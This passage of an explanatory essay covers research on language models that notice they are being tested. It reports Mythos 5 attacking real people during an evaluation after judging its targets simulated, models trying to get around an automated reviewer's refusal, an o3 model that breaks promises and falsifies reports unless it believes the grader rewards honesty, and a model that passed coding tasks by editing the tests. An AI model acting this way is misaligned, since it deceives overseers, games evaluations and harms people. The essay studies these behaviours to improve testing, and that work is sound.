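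A model's belief that it is being tested can also be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of the institute's own evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed deception test is therefore more informative than a passed one, which is a drawback in a release metric because developers rely on a pass when they decide to release a model.

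### What the replies can rule out

OpenAI first responds to such doubts by saying that it wrote some tests after Astra's training had ended, and it names two. In one, an automatic reviewer refuses to let the model run a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model meets a barrier such as an access error, and the share of runs in which it looked for a way around the barrier fell from 64% to 19%.

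Astra can't have practiced on these two tests, because they didn't exist during its training. The results are therefore good evidence that some of what it learned carries over to new situations, but they can't show that it believed the situations were real. OpenAI writes that tests on which a model reasons about its grading "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals", meaning tests whose questions the model saw in training. The two tests also measure respect for restrictions rather than honesty, and OpenAI doesn't say that it wrote either deception test after training.

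The replay addresses a different concern, that Astra behaves well only in scenarios researchers invented to tempt it. Such scenarios are easy to spot. UK AISI found that a more realistic setup removed most of the clues in the computer environment, but models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary work by the task itself. The models were asked to make this distinction, so the result doesn't show how often they would notice a test unprompted. Replaying employees' real tasks avoids that clue, though the simulated tools may contain others. When Sol had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

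Real tasks are also an imperfect test, because few of them give a model much reason to lie. Neither model received a level 4 flag, the rating for behavior that belongs to a broader misaligned plan. By a standard rule of thumb, seeing no cases in *n* trials rules out only rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 54,218 tasks, that is about one in 18,000, even if the monitor misses nothing. The replay also covers only a single turn by each model, in work for one company, so it can't show how Astra would behave after a long series of its own decisions, or with the public.

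OpenAI's remaining reply was to remove every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test and count again. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, a slightly larger advantage than before. If Astra had behaved well mainly when it said it was being tested, removing those tasks should have shrunk its advantage. This is good evidence that voiced awareness did not produce the result.

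A model may still notice a test without saying so. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite this finding in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) as evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record. In its own audit, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model voiced no awareness, but called this "far from enough". A more direct approach is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes.

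### Honest when the grader rewards honesty

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3. They were looking for what they call reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers, so training cannot favor the honest one.

To separate the two, the researchers had a language model write thousands of memos, news articles and papers about an invented world. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same task. The copy trained on the first set will be more honest than the other if the model follows its developer, and less honest if it follows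 its grader.

The documents always describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might assume that its developers shared them. The preferences never appear in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize them there as part of a test and respond as it thinks the testers want.

In the task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and it could finish its coding work only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested two versions of o3, one from early in its reinforcement learning and one from late in it, with about 300 runs for each result. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

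| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers prefer to compare odds, because a percentage near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to that limit. Breaking the promise 87% of the time means odds of about 6.7 to 1, and 9% means about 0.1 to 1. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds by about 68 late in training, compared with about 2 early on. The late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87% even before it had read any documents. It became mostly honest only after reading documents that said the grader favored honesty, even though the same documents said its developer's leadership wanted the task finished.

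The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They gave 14 coding tests to each of four versions of o3 from successive stages of training. On average, the last version gave more weight to the grader's preferences, relative to those of users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws, than the first version did. The weights of those other three relative to one another changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to anything it had read.

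Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on another model. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, which it learned to pass by editing the tests. In a comparison of two ways to write the same code, the grader's influence rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one.

The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't show how a released model would behave. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that if it found nothing in a new model, the documents might be at fault. A later model might notice that someone had implanted its beliefs. Still, OpenAI reports that written reasoning about grading and monitoring increased slightly during the training of Astra, a newer model,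 by amounts that varied between datasets.

If the late version of o3 had taken a release test that it believed rewarded honesty, it would have kept its promise 91% of the time. The other copy, from the same training run, kept it 13% of the time. A developer who saw only the first figure would have learned that the model knew what the grader rewarded. More honesty rewards could widen this gap if they mainly teach the model to recognize when its honesty is being scored. Rewards for honest confessions carry the same risk, because the model may learn that only the confession is scored for honesty.

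Honesty rewards may still be useful, since training with them might produce a model that is honest everywhere. But a high score doesn't show whether this happened or whether the model is honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. To find out, a developer needs evidence from situations where the model expects no reward for honesty, or expects a reward for lying. Such situations are hard to create for a model that suspects a test in nearly every case.

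### Videos do not change when someone measures them

Recommender systems mostly don't have this problem. A video doesn't change when YouTube runs an experiment, so testing a new ranking on 1% of users is a fair guide to how today's videos would do if everyone had it. Platforms can also keep some users on the old ranking for longer to catch effects on users that take months to appear.

Video creators may adapt to what the platform measures, as Facebook's publishers did, but usually only after launch. The platform's test was accurate for the old content but becomes outdated as new content replaces it.

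A language model writes its answers during the test, so it can adapt to the test immediately. It can then go back to other behavior afterward, which means its score can already be wrong when the developer publishes it.

Measuring a model while real people use it is the closest equivalent to a platform's live experiment. OpenAI now monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools for misaligned behavior. This data contains no invented scenarios for the model to recognize, but it arrives after the release decision, by which time any lie that the earlier tests missed has already reached a user.
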